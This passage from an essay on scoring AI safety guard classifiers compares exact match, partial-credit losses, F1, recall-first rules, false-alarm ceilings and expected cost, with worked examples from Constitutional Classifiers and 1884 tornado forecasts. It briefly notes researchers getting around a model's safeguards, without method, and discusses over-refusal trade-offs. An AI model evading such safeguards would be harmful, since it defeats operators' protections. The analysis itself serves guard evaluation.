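The rules also agree when the labels are conditionally independent, which means that for a given text, learning whether one label applies gives no information about the others. Labels can meet this condition and still often occur together in a dataset. For example, threats of violence and mentions of weapons may go together in real traffic because both are visible in the same texts. The condition fails when several labels depend on the same fact and the text doesn't reveal it. In the gun example, learning that the user is at risk of self-harm would also establish that "weapons" applies.

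Dembczyński and colleagues then calculated how much worse a classifier can score by following the rule for the wrong metric. Following the per-label rule can lower exact match by up to, but not including, 50 percentage points, whatever the number of labels. With more than three labels, following the exact-match rule can raise per-label error by almost (c − 2)/(c + 2), where c is the number of labels. That limit is 33 points with four labels, 67 with ten and 75 with 14. In the gun example, following the wrong rule worsens either metric by 10 points.

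These are worst cases, and the second is quite artificial because it is hard to think of a real message that would fit it. Getting near 67 points with ten labels requires "no harm" to have a probability of just over one in twelve, with the rest split evenly among the eleven combinations that contain at least nine of the labels.

### What happens with trained classifiers

Real classifiers have to estimate the probabilities, so a developer can't work out how to train one from the theory alone. Dembczyński and colleagues tested eight learning methods on four datasets, none of them about harm. On Yeast, which has 14 labels, training a separate classifier for each label gave the lowest per-label error, 19.8%, but an exact match of 15.9%. Treating every combination of labels as its own class gave a per-label error of 21.0% and the highest exact match, 24.9%.

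This case is better evidence than OpenAI's table that the choice of metric can determine how methods rank, because the data and predictions stay the same and only the metric changes. The difference in per-label error is small enough that chance might explain it, but the difference in exact match is too large for that. On two of the other datasets, Scene and Medical, the best methods did well on both metrics.

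Wu and Zhu found that training a classifier to maximise exact match often produces a lower exact match than training it to minimise per-label error. They trained a linear classifier each way on each of six datasets. The classifier trained on per-label error had the lower per-label error on all six and the higher exact match on the four with 5 to 53 labels. On the dataset with five labels, its exact match was 47.1%, against 39.6% for the other classifier. The classifier trained for exact match had the higher exact match only on the datasets with 101 and 159 labels, scoring 11.1% against 7.9% on the first and 19.8% against 19.0% on the second.

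Their explanation is that exact match is harder to learn from limited examples. The guarantee they prove for the exact-match score weakens in proportion to the number of labels when a classifier is trained on per-label error, but only with the square root of that number when it is trained directly on exact match. Training on exact match therefore has an advantage when there are many labels, but when there are few, it matters more that per-label error is easier to learn.

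Wu and Zhu leave open whether their training method is good enough to find the most likely combination of labels, so a better method might change the results. Still, guards with 13 or 14 labels are within the range where training on each label separately did well, so a developer can reasonably train a guard that way and use exact match only to test it.

### Giving credit for partly right answers

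Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2022), in *A flexible class of dependence-aware multi-label loss functions*, criticise both per-label error and exact match as too extreme. Per-label error is usually close to zero, while exact match is usually low and doesn't distinguish an almost correct answer from a completely wrong one. They propose a family of metrics in between, in which an item gets a credit between 0 and 1 that depends on how many of its labels are right. The loss is one minus the credit.

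They describe two versions. If r labels are right, then

- polynomial credit = (r/c)^α, for some α ≥ 1
- binomial credit = (number of ways to choose k labels from the r right ones) / (number of ways to choose k labels from all c)

The binomial credit is the share of all groups of k labels in which every label is right. With k = 1 it equals per-label accuracy, and with k = c it equals exact match. The polynomial credit also starts at per-label accuracy, with α = 1, and approaches exact match as α grows. For an item with ten labels, the binomial credit works out as follows:

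| Group size k | 10 labels right | 9 labels right | 5 labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (per-label accuracy) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 10 (exact match) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting k = 5 may be a sensible compromise for some operators. It gives half the credit to an answer with one mistake and almost none to an answer that is wrong on half the labels.

In the gun example, the best answer depends on α. There are two labels, so an answer with one right label gets a credit of (1/2)^α. The expected credit is 0.4 + 0.3 × (1/2)^α for "no harm" and 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/2)^α for "weapons only". The two are equal at α = 2, where a half-right answer gets a quarter of the credit of a fully right one. The classifier should flag the message for weapons if a half-right answer gets more than that, and answer "no harm" if it gets less.

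The best answer can also change abruptly as k increases. In a five-label example from Hüllermeier and colleagues, moving from k = 3 to k = 4 reverses all five of its labels.

Scores across the whole range of k can show how a classifier reaches its exact-match score. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a case where three labels always apply together or not at all. One classifier judges each label separately and is right 80% of the time on each. Another always gives all three labels or none, and is right half the time. Their exact-match scores are almost the same, at 51.2% and 50%. But the first classifier's loss rises from 0.20 at k = 1 to 0.36 at k = 2 and 0.49 at k = 3 (the published value for k = 2, 0.32, appears to be a slip), while the second's stays at 0.50. If errors on different labels are independent, the first classifier produces an impossible combination 48% of the time, which exact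 match alone doesn't reveal.

Another compromise is to compute F1 for each item, comparing its predicted labels with its true ones. Unlike the polynomial and binomial credits, this gives no credit for correctly leaving a label off a harmful message. In the gun example, "weapons only" has an expected F1 of 0.50 and "no harm" has 0.40, if a correct "no harm" counts as 1. Maximizing expected F1 also requires its own decision rule. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, prove that with more than two labels, the per-label rule can leave an item's expected F1 as much as 0.5 below the maximum.

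### Is a half-right answer as bad as a miss?

The main objection to exact match is that it scores a message with a wrong second label the same as a total miss, even when one correct label is enough to block the message. Classifier A in the earlier example could therefore catch every harmful message and still come last on exact match.

For a guard that only blocks or passes messages, this objection seems decisive. The partial-credit metrics only reduce the problem, because they still subtract credit for a label that makes no difference to the user. They also treat all labels alike and penalize a missing label as much as an unnecessary one. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that some labels may matter more than others and that their framework could allow for this, but they leave the details to future work.

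Some systems respond to the full set of labels. Suppose a platform bans users for "weapons" alone but contacts a crisis worker when "self-harm" applies as well. If the classifier labels a suicidal user's message only "weapons", the platform bans the user and sends no help, which may be worse than doing nothing. A partly correct set of labels deserves no credit in such a system, and neither per-label scores nor a flag-or-pass score would show how often the classifier makes this kind of error.

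This reply doesn't apply to every system. If the labels only route messages to separate teams, as in the earlier example, a missing label means that one team doesn't respond. These losses add up across labels, so a suitably weighted per-label error is closer to the real loss than exact match is. Exact match fits best when the labels jointly determine a single response and every wrong response does about the same damage. The platform with the crisis worker meets only the first condition, because wrongly banning a hunter does less damage than failing to reach a suicidal user. Exact match would count the two errors equally.

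## The case for scoring the flag-or-pass verdict: balance, recall first, or a limit on false alarms

Many guards only block a message or let it pass, so a common view is that a test should ignore harm labels and score only the verdict. Scoring only the verdict also makes it easier to compare guards whose lists of harms don't match.

On a given test set, a guard's recall and false-alarm rate fully describe the errors in its flag-or-pass verdicts. The choice is easy if one guard is better on both, but often one catches more harm while the other blocks fewer harmless messages. To choose between them, some evaluators combine the two kinds of error into F1, some put recall first, and some set a maximum false-alarm rate and look for the highest recall within it.

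### F1 as a headline score

Artificial Analysis used F1 as the headline metric in its 2026 comparison of guard models. NVIDIA, its partner in the project, sells guard models and had several in the comparison, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. Every model judged the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest (a mix of synthetic and human-written prompts) and 450 from XSTest. Artificial Analysis converted each answer to safe or unsafe, computed F1 on each dataset and took the unweighted mean of the three scores so that ToxicChat wouldn't dominate.

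F1 has advantages over the share of correct verdicts. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are harmful, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 93% of the time but have an F1 of zero. One that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.13. F1 also includes precision, which moderators experience directly. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, criticise F1 but count its use of precision in its favour. When real attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a security analyst with false alarms, and this shows up as low precision.

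*TRACE*, which ranks 18 guards by F1, calls it a "reliable indicator" of correct safety judgements. Artificial Analysis is more cautious and also plots recall against the share of safe content allowed (one minus the false-alarm rate), because F1 doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. It advises social platforms and creative tools to favour guards with few false alarms, and clinical tools and child-safety services to favour recall. This advice is sensible, but it means neither group should choose a guard by its F1 score.

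### F1 depends on how common harm is

With recall r, false-alarm rate f and prevalence π, the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π)

Suppose guard G has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, while guard H has 70% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Neither guard changes from one row to the next in this table:

| Prevalence | F1 of G | F1 of H | Precision of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.92** | 0.82 | 95% |
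| 7% | 0.70 | **0.76** | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | **0.12** | 1.8% |

G has a higher F1 than H when more than about 11.5% of messages are harmful, and a lower F1 when the share is below that. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, G would therefore score higher, even if the classifier is for a product where harm is rare and H would have the higher F1.

Prevalence also affects comparisons between datasets. G would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are harmful, and 0.70 on ToxicChat, even if its error rates were the same on both. A reader who saw only the F1 scores might conclude that ToxicChat was harder.

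The same problem affects one of the main findings in *TRACE*, that guards judge a model's written reasoning less well than prompts. In that benchmark, 57% of the prompts are unsafe but only 46% of the reasoning traces are. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on reasoning traces, has an F1 of 0.88 on prompts and 0.84 on traces. If it caught 90% of the unsafe prompts, the change in prevalence alone would lower its F1 to 0.85, so most of its drop might be due to prevalence rather than to traces being harder to judge. PolyGuard-8B's drop, from 0.91 to 0.83, is too large for prevalence alone to explain. High prevalence also raises the F1 of a guard that flags everything. On the *TRACE* prompts, such a guard would have an F1 of about 0.73, higher than six of the 18 guards.

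*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) therefore recommends publishing recall for each class when there are only a few classes. For a flag-or-pass verdict, that means recall and the false-alarm rate. With both rates, readers can use the formula above with the prevalence in their own traffic, which they can't do with F1 alone.

### The price that F1 puts on a miss

Anyone who chooses a threshold to maximize F1 also sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, usually without knowing it. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that with calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

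The numerator of F1 is 2TP, twice the number of harmful items flagged. The denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of items flagged plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item, with probability s of being harmful, adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2s to the numerator. The fraction rises only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so flagging the item helps when s > F1/2. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result with calculus.

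The cost ratio λ leads to a threshold too. Passing an item with probability s of being harmful has an expected cost of sλ, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − s. Flagging is therefore cheaper when s > 1/(1 + λ). Setting this threshold equal to F1/2 gives the cost ratio that F1 implies:

λ = 2/F1 − 1

| Highest F1 the classifier can reach | Best threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
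| 0.95 | 0.475 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 19 |

So a developer who tunes a good classifier for F1 treats a miss as only slightly worse than a false alarm. The developer would treat a miss as 50 times worse, the ratio in the earlier example, only if the best achievable F1 were as low as 0.04.

The same exchange rate applies when someone compares finished guards. Suppose one guard catches 80 of 100 harmful messages and raises 20 false alarms, while another catches 90 and raises 35. Both have an F1 of 0.8, because the 10 extra catches offset the 15 extra false alarms. Marwah and colleagues object that F1 treats the two kinds of error equally, but this is strictly true only near a perfect score.

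The bigger problem is that the weight F1 gives a miss depends on things that have nothing to do with harm. If a developer improves a classifier so that its best F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the implied weight of a miss falls from 3 false alarms to 1.5, although a missed message does as much damage as before. The weight also depends on the share of harmful messages in the test set. For guard G, a miss counts as much as 1.2 false alarms when 50% of messages are harmful, 1.8 when 7% are, and 57 when 0.1% are.

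Under F1, the best decision on a message can depend on the other messages in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive (here, harmful). If no other item in the batch has a higher probability, flagging it maximises expected F1. But if many other items each have a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the item should pass. It's hard to justify blocking or answering one user's question because of what other users happened to send.

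They also prove that when a classifier gives every item the same score, and so can't tell harmful from harmless, flagging everything maximises expected F1, however rare harm is. This can cause trouble when developers tune a separate threshold for each label. In a case study on tagging medical articles with 26,853 subject headings, Lipton and colleagues found that a classifier tuned for macro F1 would often assign rare headings if it had lost the information needed to recognise them. A guard tuned the same way could raise the most false alarms for the harms it detects worst.

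A weighted version, Fβ, makes recall count for more when β is above 1. By the same argument, it implicitly gives a miss (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1 times the weight of a false alarm, where Fβ is the best achievable score. With β = 2 and a best score of 0.8, a miss counts as much as 5.25 false alarms, compared with 1.5 under F1 at the same score. A developer could raise β until this weight seemed right, but it would still change with the classifier and the test set.

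### Recall first

A missed request for help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths, while a false alarm usually wastes some of a user's time. People who emphasize this difference judge a guard mainly by what it misses and see little reason to balance the two errors. A comparison of 14 models, discussed later, ranks them by recall.

Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, despite expecting many false alarms, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Harmless and harmful biology requests are also hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The false alarms did relatively little harm because users still got an answer from a less capable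 model. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

The wide safety margin mentioned earlier follows the same policy, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says this classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but it gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off.

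Recall is flawed as a metric because flagging everything scores 100%. Ranking guards by recall and using false alarms only to break ties treats one miss as worse than any number of false alarms. Any guard that misses one harmful message would then rank below a rule that flags every message.

Anthropic doesn't give misses infinite weight in practice. Two months after launch, it narrowed the biology classifier to let many more everyday health and educational questions through, while still blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. It checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content, but an operator who gave misses infinite weight would have needed a stronger guarantee.

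*How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) sets out a more workable version of recall first. The operator considers only classifiers whose miss rate is below a fixed limit, such as 1%, and picks the one with the fewest false alarms. A classifier that flags everything would still meet the limit, but it would rank below any other classifier that did.

This rule is hard to apply to harm classifiers because it requires good evidence about misses. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%, a tester would need a random sample of 299 harmful messages with no misses. The messages would also have to resemble future attacks, but attackers change their methods once a guard starts to block them. Harmless messages are much easier to collect, which is a practical reason to put the limit on false alarms instead.

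### A limit on false alarms

The rule with a limit on false alarms comes from classical statistics, where it is known as the Neyman–Pearson rule. For a harm classifier, it says:

maximise recall, subject to false-alarm rate ≤ α

Here α is the highest false-alarm rate the operator allows. In theory, the best classifier flags a text x when P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless) is above a constant, chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals α. In practice, a developer lowers the threshold until the guard flags a share α of known harmless messages, then measures recall at that threshold. Two guards tested this way have the same false-alarm rate, so the one with higher recall is better at that rate.

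The best argument for a limit on false alarms is that people can choose one sensibly. A product manager may well know that blocking more than one harmless message in 1,000 would drive users away, but have no idea how many blocked harmless messages are as bad as one missed attack. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) makes this argument for medicine, where an upper limit on an error rate can be easier to interpret and choose than a weight for each kind of error.

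*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, warns that a classifier's true error rate can exceed the ceiling even when its rate on the test sample equals it. If a developer with a 0.1% ceiling sets the threshold at the point where the guard flags exactly five of 5,000 harmless test messages, the true false-alarm rate will be above 0.1% about 60% of the time.

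In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) address this by requiring the classifier to stay under the ceiling with high probability. In the example, a developer who wanted to be 95% sure would have to choose a threshold at which the guard flagged only one of the 5,000 messages. This safety margin lowers recall somewhat and shrinks as the number of harmless test messages grows.

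### How Anthropic reports its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains guards called Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their first prototype prioritized robustness and had "impractically high refusal rates".

For the improved version, they used a Neyman–Pearson rule with three limits on false alarms. They tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the false-alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for conversations with several turns and could be at most 5% for single-turn queries. On OR-Bench, a test for needless refusals, the rate could rise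 by at most 5 percentage points.

The resulting system blocked 95% of the attacks in an automated test, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so chance could easily have moved the figure by 0.1 points or more.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe newer designs. For most comparisons, they set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, then measured how well it resisted attacks. They also report refusals on real traffic and the results of tests in which people tried to break each system. In these tests, an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

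| System | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

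The first two systems in the table both had thresholds set to 0.1% on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as many queries as the other on real traffic. Limiting false alarms on test data therefore only roughly controls the false-alarm rate in use.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production version's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, the two rates come from different traffic samples and from classifiers trained on different rules. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that to 0.050% is only about 32%. Two of the newer designs refused even less.

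Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The difference is small if nearly all refusals are mistakes. But 0.05% is only 50 queries in 100,000, so if 10 of those were harmful, a fifth of the refusals would be correct.

The figures for serious vulnerabilities are less certain than the refusal rates. The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If its true rate were the same as for the separate classifiers, testers would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time.

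A low average can also hide a high false-alarm rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable on chemistry questions. If 1% of queries were about chemistry and all the false alarms were on those queries, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of chemistry questions. An operator who cares about students and researchers would need a separate limit on the false-alarm rate for them.

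### The cliff, and the price behind a ceiling

A limit on the false-alarm rate rules out any guard that exceeds it, even slightly, and ignores differences in false alarms among guards that stay within it. With a limit of 0.1%, a guard with 60% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.099% would beat one with 99% recall and a rate of 0.101%. A guard with 61% recall and a rate of 0.1% would also beat one with 60% recall and no false alarms.

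In Anthropic's figures, the choice of system can depend heavily on where the limit is set. If an operator allowed refusals on up to 0.1% of real traffic, all four systems would qualify, and the production version would have the lowest vulnerability rate. A limit of 0.04% would exclude the production version and leave two designs with almost identical vulnerability rates. Yet the production version refuses only 14 more queries in 100,000 than the two-stage design with the lowest refusal rate. Few people would reject it over those 14 refusals regardless of how much protection it added.

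A ceiling on the false-alarm rate also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose raising the ceiling from 0.1% to 0.2% would increase recall from 90% to 92%. In a million messages, 100 of them harmful, this would catch 2 more harmful messages and add about 1,000 false alarms, or 500 for each extra catch. An operator who keeps the lower ceiling is acting as if a miss is less bad than 500 false alarms. If 1,000 of the million messages were harmful, the same decision would imply that a miss is less bad than about 50 false alarms, a tenth as many.

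Limiting error rates is closely related to weighting errors. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) finds classifiers that meet error limits by solving a problem with weighted errors. In the two-class case, if scores are calibrated and the limit on false alarms leads to a threshold t, the implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm is (1 − t)/t. At a threshold of 0.02, one miss counts as much as 49 false alarms.

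An operator who set a ceiling on false alarms to avoid weighing them against missed harmful queries can therefore use this calculation to check the ceiling. If the implied trade-off looks absurd, the ceiling is probably wrong. Outsiders can't do this with Anthropic's published figures, which give vulnerabilities per attack query rather than the share of harmful queries that each system would miss in real traffic.

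Some limits on false alarms need no such defence. A company may have promised customers that it will wrongly block no more than one message in 1,000, or its review team may be able to handle only 200 appeals a day. Going over the limit then causes problems beyond the individual errors, and it is reasonable to treat those problems as starting abruptly at the limit.

### Stating the cost instead

Defenders of these metrics can cite Opitz, who argues that no metric can be perfect because reducing the counts of correct and incorrect decisions to one number always loses information. On this view, F1 or a limit on false alarms can be a legitimate choice if the evaluator explains why it suits the task. Opitz also suggests reporting more than one metric and accepting several winners when no metric has a strong case.

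Evaluators rarely explain why they chose a metric. Opitz examined 42 papers describing shared tasks, competitions in which research teams build classifiers for the same problem. Only about 11% gave a sensible argument for their metric, and about 74% gave none or said something like "as is standard". Fewer than a quarter included a formula, although two different metrics are called "macro F1" and their scores can differ by as much as 0.5.

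Marwah and colleagues would replace F1 with a score that includes the cost ratio openly:

cost score = (1/precision − 1) × recall + λ × (1 − recall)

The first term is the number of false alarms per harmful item, and the second is the miss rate multiplied by the cost of a miss. A lower score is better. On a fixed test set, the score ranks classifiers in the same order as expected cost. Marwah and colleagues used it to set thresholds on five cybersecurity datasets with several cost ratios. When the two errors had unequal costs, these thresholds reduced the total cost by an average of 49% compared with thresholds chosen by F1. Some saving was almost certain because they measured it with the same costs used to set the thresholds, but the size of the saving shows that tuning for F1 can raise the total cost considerably.

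Someone has to choose λ, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. Opitz's standard weakens this objection, since an evaluator who has to justify F1 or a ceiling on false alarms also has to justify the weighting it implies. A rough estimate of λ may be enough. At 7% prevalence, guard H has a higher F1 than guard G, but G has the lower cost score whenever λ is above about 2.7. With λ = 10, the cost score is 1.7 for G and 3.1 for H. An operator screening for malware requests doesn't need to know whether a miss is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm to see that G is the better choice on that traffic.

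## The case for putting a price on each error

Weather forecasters faced the same problem in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent that spring forecasting whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Finley made 2,803 forecasts:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
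| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts, then, were worse than useless if judged by the share that were correct. Yet they warned of a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one came, and raised false alarms on only 2.6% of the others. False alarms did some harm too. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) quotes Finley saying that one aim of the army's tornado research was to spare people "needless anxiety or fear".

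The logician C. S. Peirce responded that November with a short note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Part of it gives an expression for the average profit per prediction, which sets the gain from correct warnings against the loss from false ones. If a correct warning saves g and a false one costs l, then Finley's forecasts earned

average profit = (28g − 72l) / 2,803

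Finley issued 28 correct tornado warnings and 72 false ones. His forecasts were better than never forecasting a tornado, which has zero net benefit, if the benefit of a correct warning was more than 2.6 times the harm of a false one (72/28). That seems likely if correct warnings gave families time to reach a cellar.

The same comparison works with the cost ratio λ. The total cost is 23λ + 72 for Finley's forecasts, 51λ for never warning, and 2,752 for always warning. Finley's forecasts have the lowest total cost when λ is between about 2.6 and 117.

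### From a price to a threshold

The weight given to each error also determines when to give a warning. According to Murphy, a writer named Nichols explained in 1890 that the more a correct warning is worth compared with the damage from a wrong one, the less likely the event needs to be to justify one. For example, a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify forecasting rain.

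For a message with probability s of being harmful, the rule given earlier is

flag when s > 1/(1 + λ)

That version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan allows a cost for every combination of decision and truth. Flagging is then cheaper when

s × [C(pass, harmful) − C(flag, harmful)] > (1 − s) × [C(flag, harmless) − C(pass, harmless)]

The first bracket is what flagging saves if the message is harmful, and the second is what it wastes if the message is harmless. λ is the first divided by the second, and the threshold is still 1/(1 + λ). Suppose a person reviews every flagged message at a cost of 1, and a miss costs 50. Flagging then saves 49 on a harmful message and wastes 1 on a harmless one, so λ is 49 and the threshold is 2%.

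| Cost ratio λ | Flag when the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

At λ = 1,000, the operator should block a message that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The probability s has to be right for the traffic where the classifier runs, and a score learned from a test-like mix of data usually isn't. Elkan proves that the score can be corrected by multiplying each message's odds, s/(1 − s), by the overall odds of harm in real traffic and dividing by the overall odds of harm in the training data.

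Suppose half the training messages were harmful, but only 1 in 10,000 is harmful in use. In training, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful. In use, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. The message should therefore pass even at λ = 1,000, where the threshold is a probability of about 0.001, or 0.1%. That threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.91 on the classifier's original scale, so an operator who entered 0.001 in the software would block far too many messages.

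The correction assumes that only prevalence changes, so that harmful messages in use look like those in training. Attackers give good reason to doubt this. The correction also needs accurate probabilities, and Elkan notes that some classifiers give scores that are too extreme even though they rank items well. For these, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment.

### A price for each kind of harm

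So far, every miss has had the same price. An operator can instead set a price for each kind of harm, as in this invented table:

| What the message contains | Cost of passing it | Cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful | 0 | 1 |
| Hate | 5 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 50 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | 500 | 0 |

The principle is still to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If a message has at most one kind of harm, with probability pₖ for kind k and p₀ for none, the rule is

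block when λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … > p₀

If a message carries only one of these risks, blocking it is justified when the probability is above 16.7% for hate, 2.0% for self-harm or 0.2% for cyber misuse. When it carries several, the risks add up. A message with a 10% chance of being hate and a 1% chance of being about self-harm is below both thresholds, yet passing it has an expected loss of 5 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.0, against 0.89 for blocking it. A guard that checks each label only against its own threshold would wrongly let it pass.

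The same prices can rank finished classifiers. In the earlier example, classifier D missed 50 hate messages and 40 about self-harm, while E missed 150 and 5. If every wrong label fell on a harmless message, D raised 60 false alarms and E raised 155. At prices of 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed hate message and 50 for a missed self-harm message, D's errors cost 60 + 250 + 2,000 = 2,310, and E's cost 155 + 750 + 250 = 1,155. If the other two prices stay the same, E has the lower total whenever a missed self-harm message is priced above 17. Micro and macro F1 disagreed about these two classifiers, and an operator could not have found this threshold from either score.

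The price of an error can vary from item to item. In Elkan's card-payment example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. When Elkan's gains from correct decisions are also counted, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2%.

Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants sets the cost of a bad loan at 5, the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, and the cost of correct decisions at zero. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The 1 is a lost profit, so a repaid loan should instead count as a gain of 1. This mistake distorts comparisons between groups with different shares of good customers, though it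 doesn't change which loans to refuse or which classifier has the lowest cost on a given test set. A company comparing guard costs across two products could make the same mistake.

### Expected cost instead of F1

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) argues that expected cost should replace F1 and most other scores for yes-or-no decisions. Some popular metrics are already expected costs with an implicit value of λ, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. The plain error rate sets λ = 1. The balanced error rate, which averages the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, sets λ = (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of items that are harmful. A miss therefore counts as much as about 13 false alarms on a test set where 7% of items are harmful, and as much as 9,999 where 1 in 10,000 is.

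F1 isn't an expected cost, and Ferrer shows exactly where it departs from one:

1 − F1 = (misses + false alarms) / (harmful items + flagged items)

The numerator of the fraction is the total cost at λ = 1, but the denominator grows with the number of items flagged. If two classifiers have the same total cost, the one that flags more has the higher F1. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful messages. A classifier with 40 misses and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.75, and one with no misses and 40 false alarms has an F1 of 0.83. Ferrer calls the extra flagging an odd thing to reward. Someone who thinks misses are worse than false alarms can raise λ and state how much worse.

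Because it is built from the two error rates, expected cost can use the prevalence of real traffic instead of the test set's. It also has a natural baseline. Ferrer divides a classifier's expected cost by that of the cheaper trivial rule, so any result above 1 means that the operator would do better to ignore the classifier. For Finley's forecasts, the result depends heavily on the price:

| Cost ratio λ | Finley's cost | Cheaper trivial rule | Normalised cost |
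|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 51 (never warn) | 1.86 |
| 10 | 302 | 510 (never warn) | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 23,072 | 2,752 (always warn) | 8.4 |

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighted accuracy, which weights each item by the cost of getting it wrong. When costs are the same for all items of a class, weighted accuracy ranks classifiers exactly as total cost does. In the paper's example, 20 of 100 items are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 80%, while one with 5 misses and 30 false alarms has 65%. The first scores roughly 30% on weighted accuracy and the second 71%, so the ranking reverses.

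The second classifier is clearly the better of the two, but 71% overstates how useful it is. Its errors cost 5 × 9 + 30 = 75, and flagging everything would cost 80. Its normalised cost is 75 / 80 ≈ 0.94, so it is only slightly better than flagging everything.

Lombardo and colleagues also tested whether one average price per error is good enough when real costs vary from item to item. Weighted accuracy closely tracked total cost in almost all the scenarios they examined. This gives some support for using average prices when an operator can't price every message separately.

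Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend expected cost for every task that ends in a decision. They reject micro and macro F1 because the two can lead to different conclusions and neither directly reflects what the task needs. They advise choosing the metric before the model or even the data, and changing it after seeing the results only for a very good reason. Expected cost has long been standard in research on recognising speakers by voice, but Ferrer knew of no other field that routinely used it.

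### Two sets of weights, two winners

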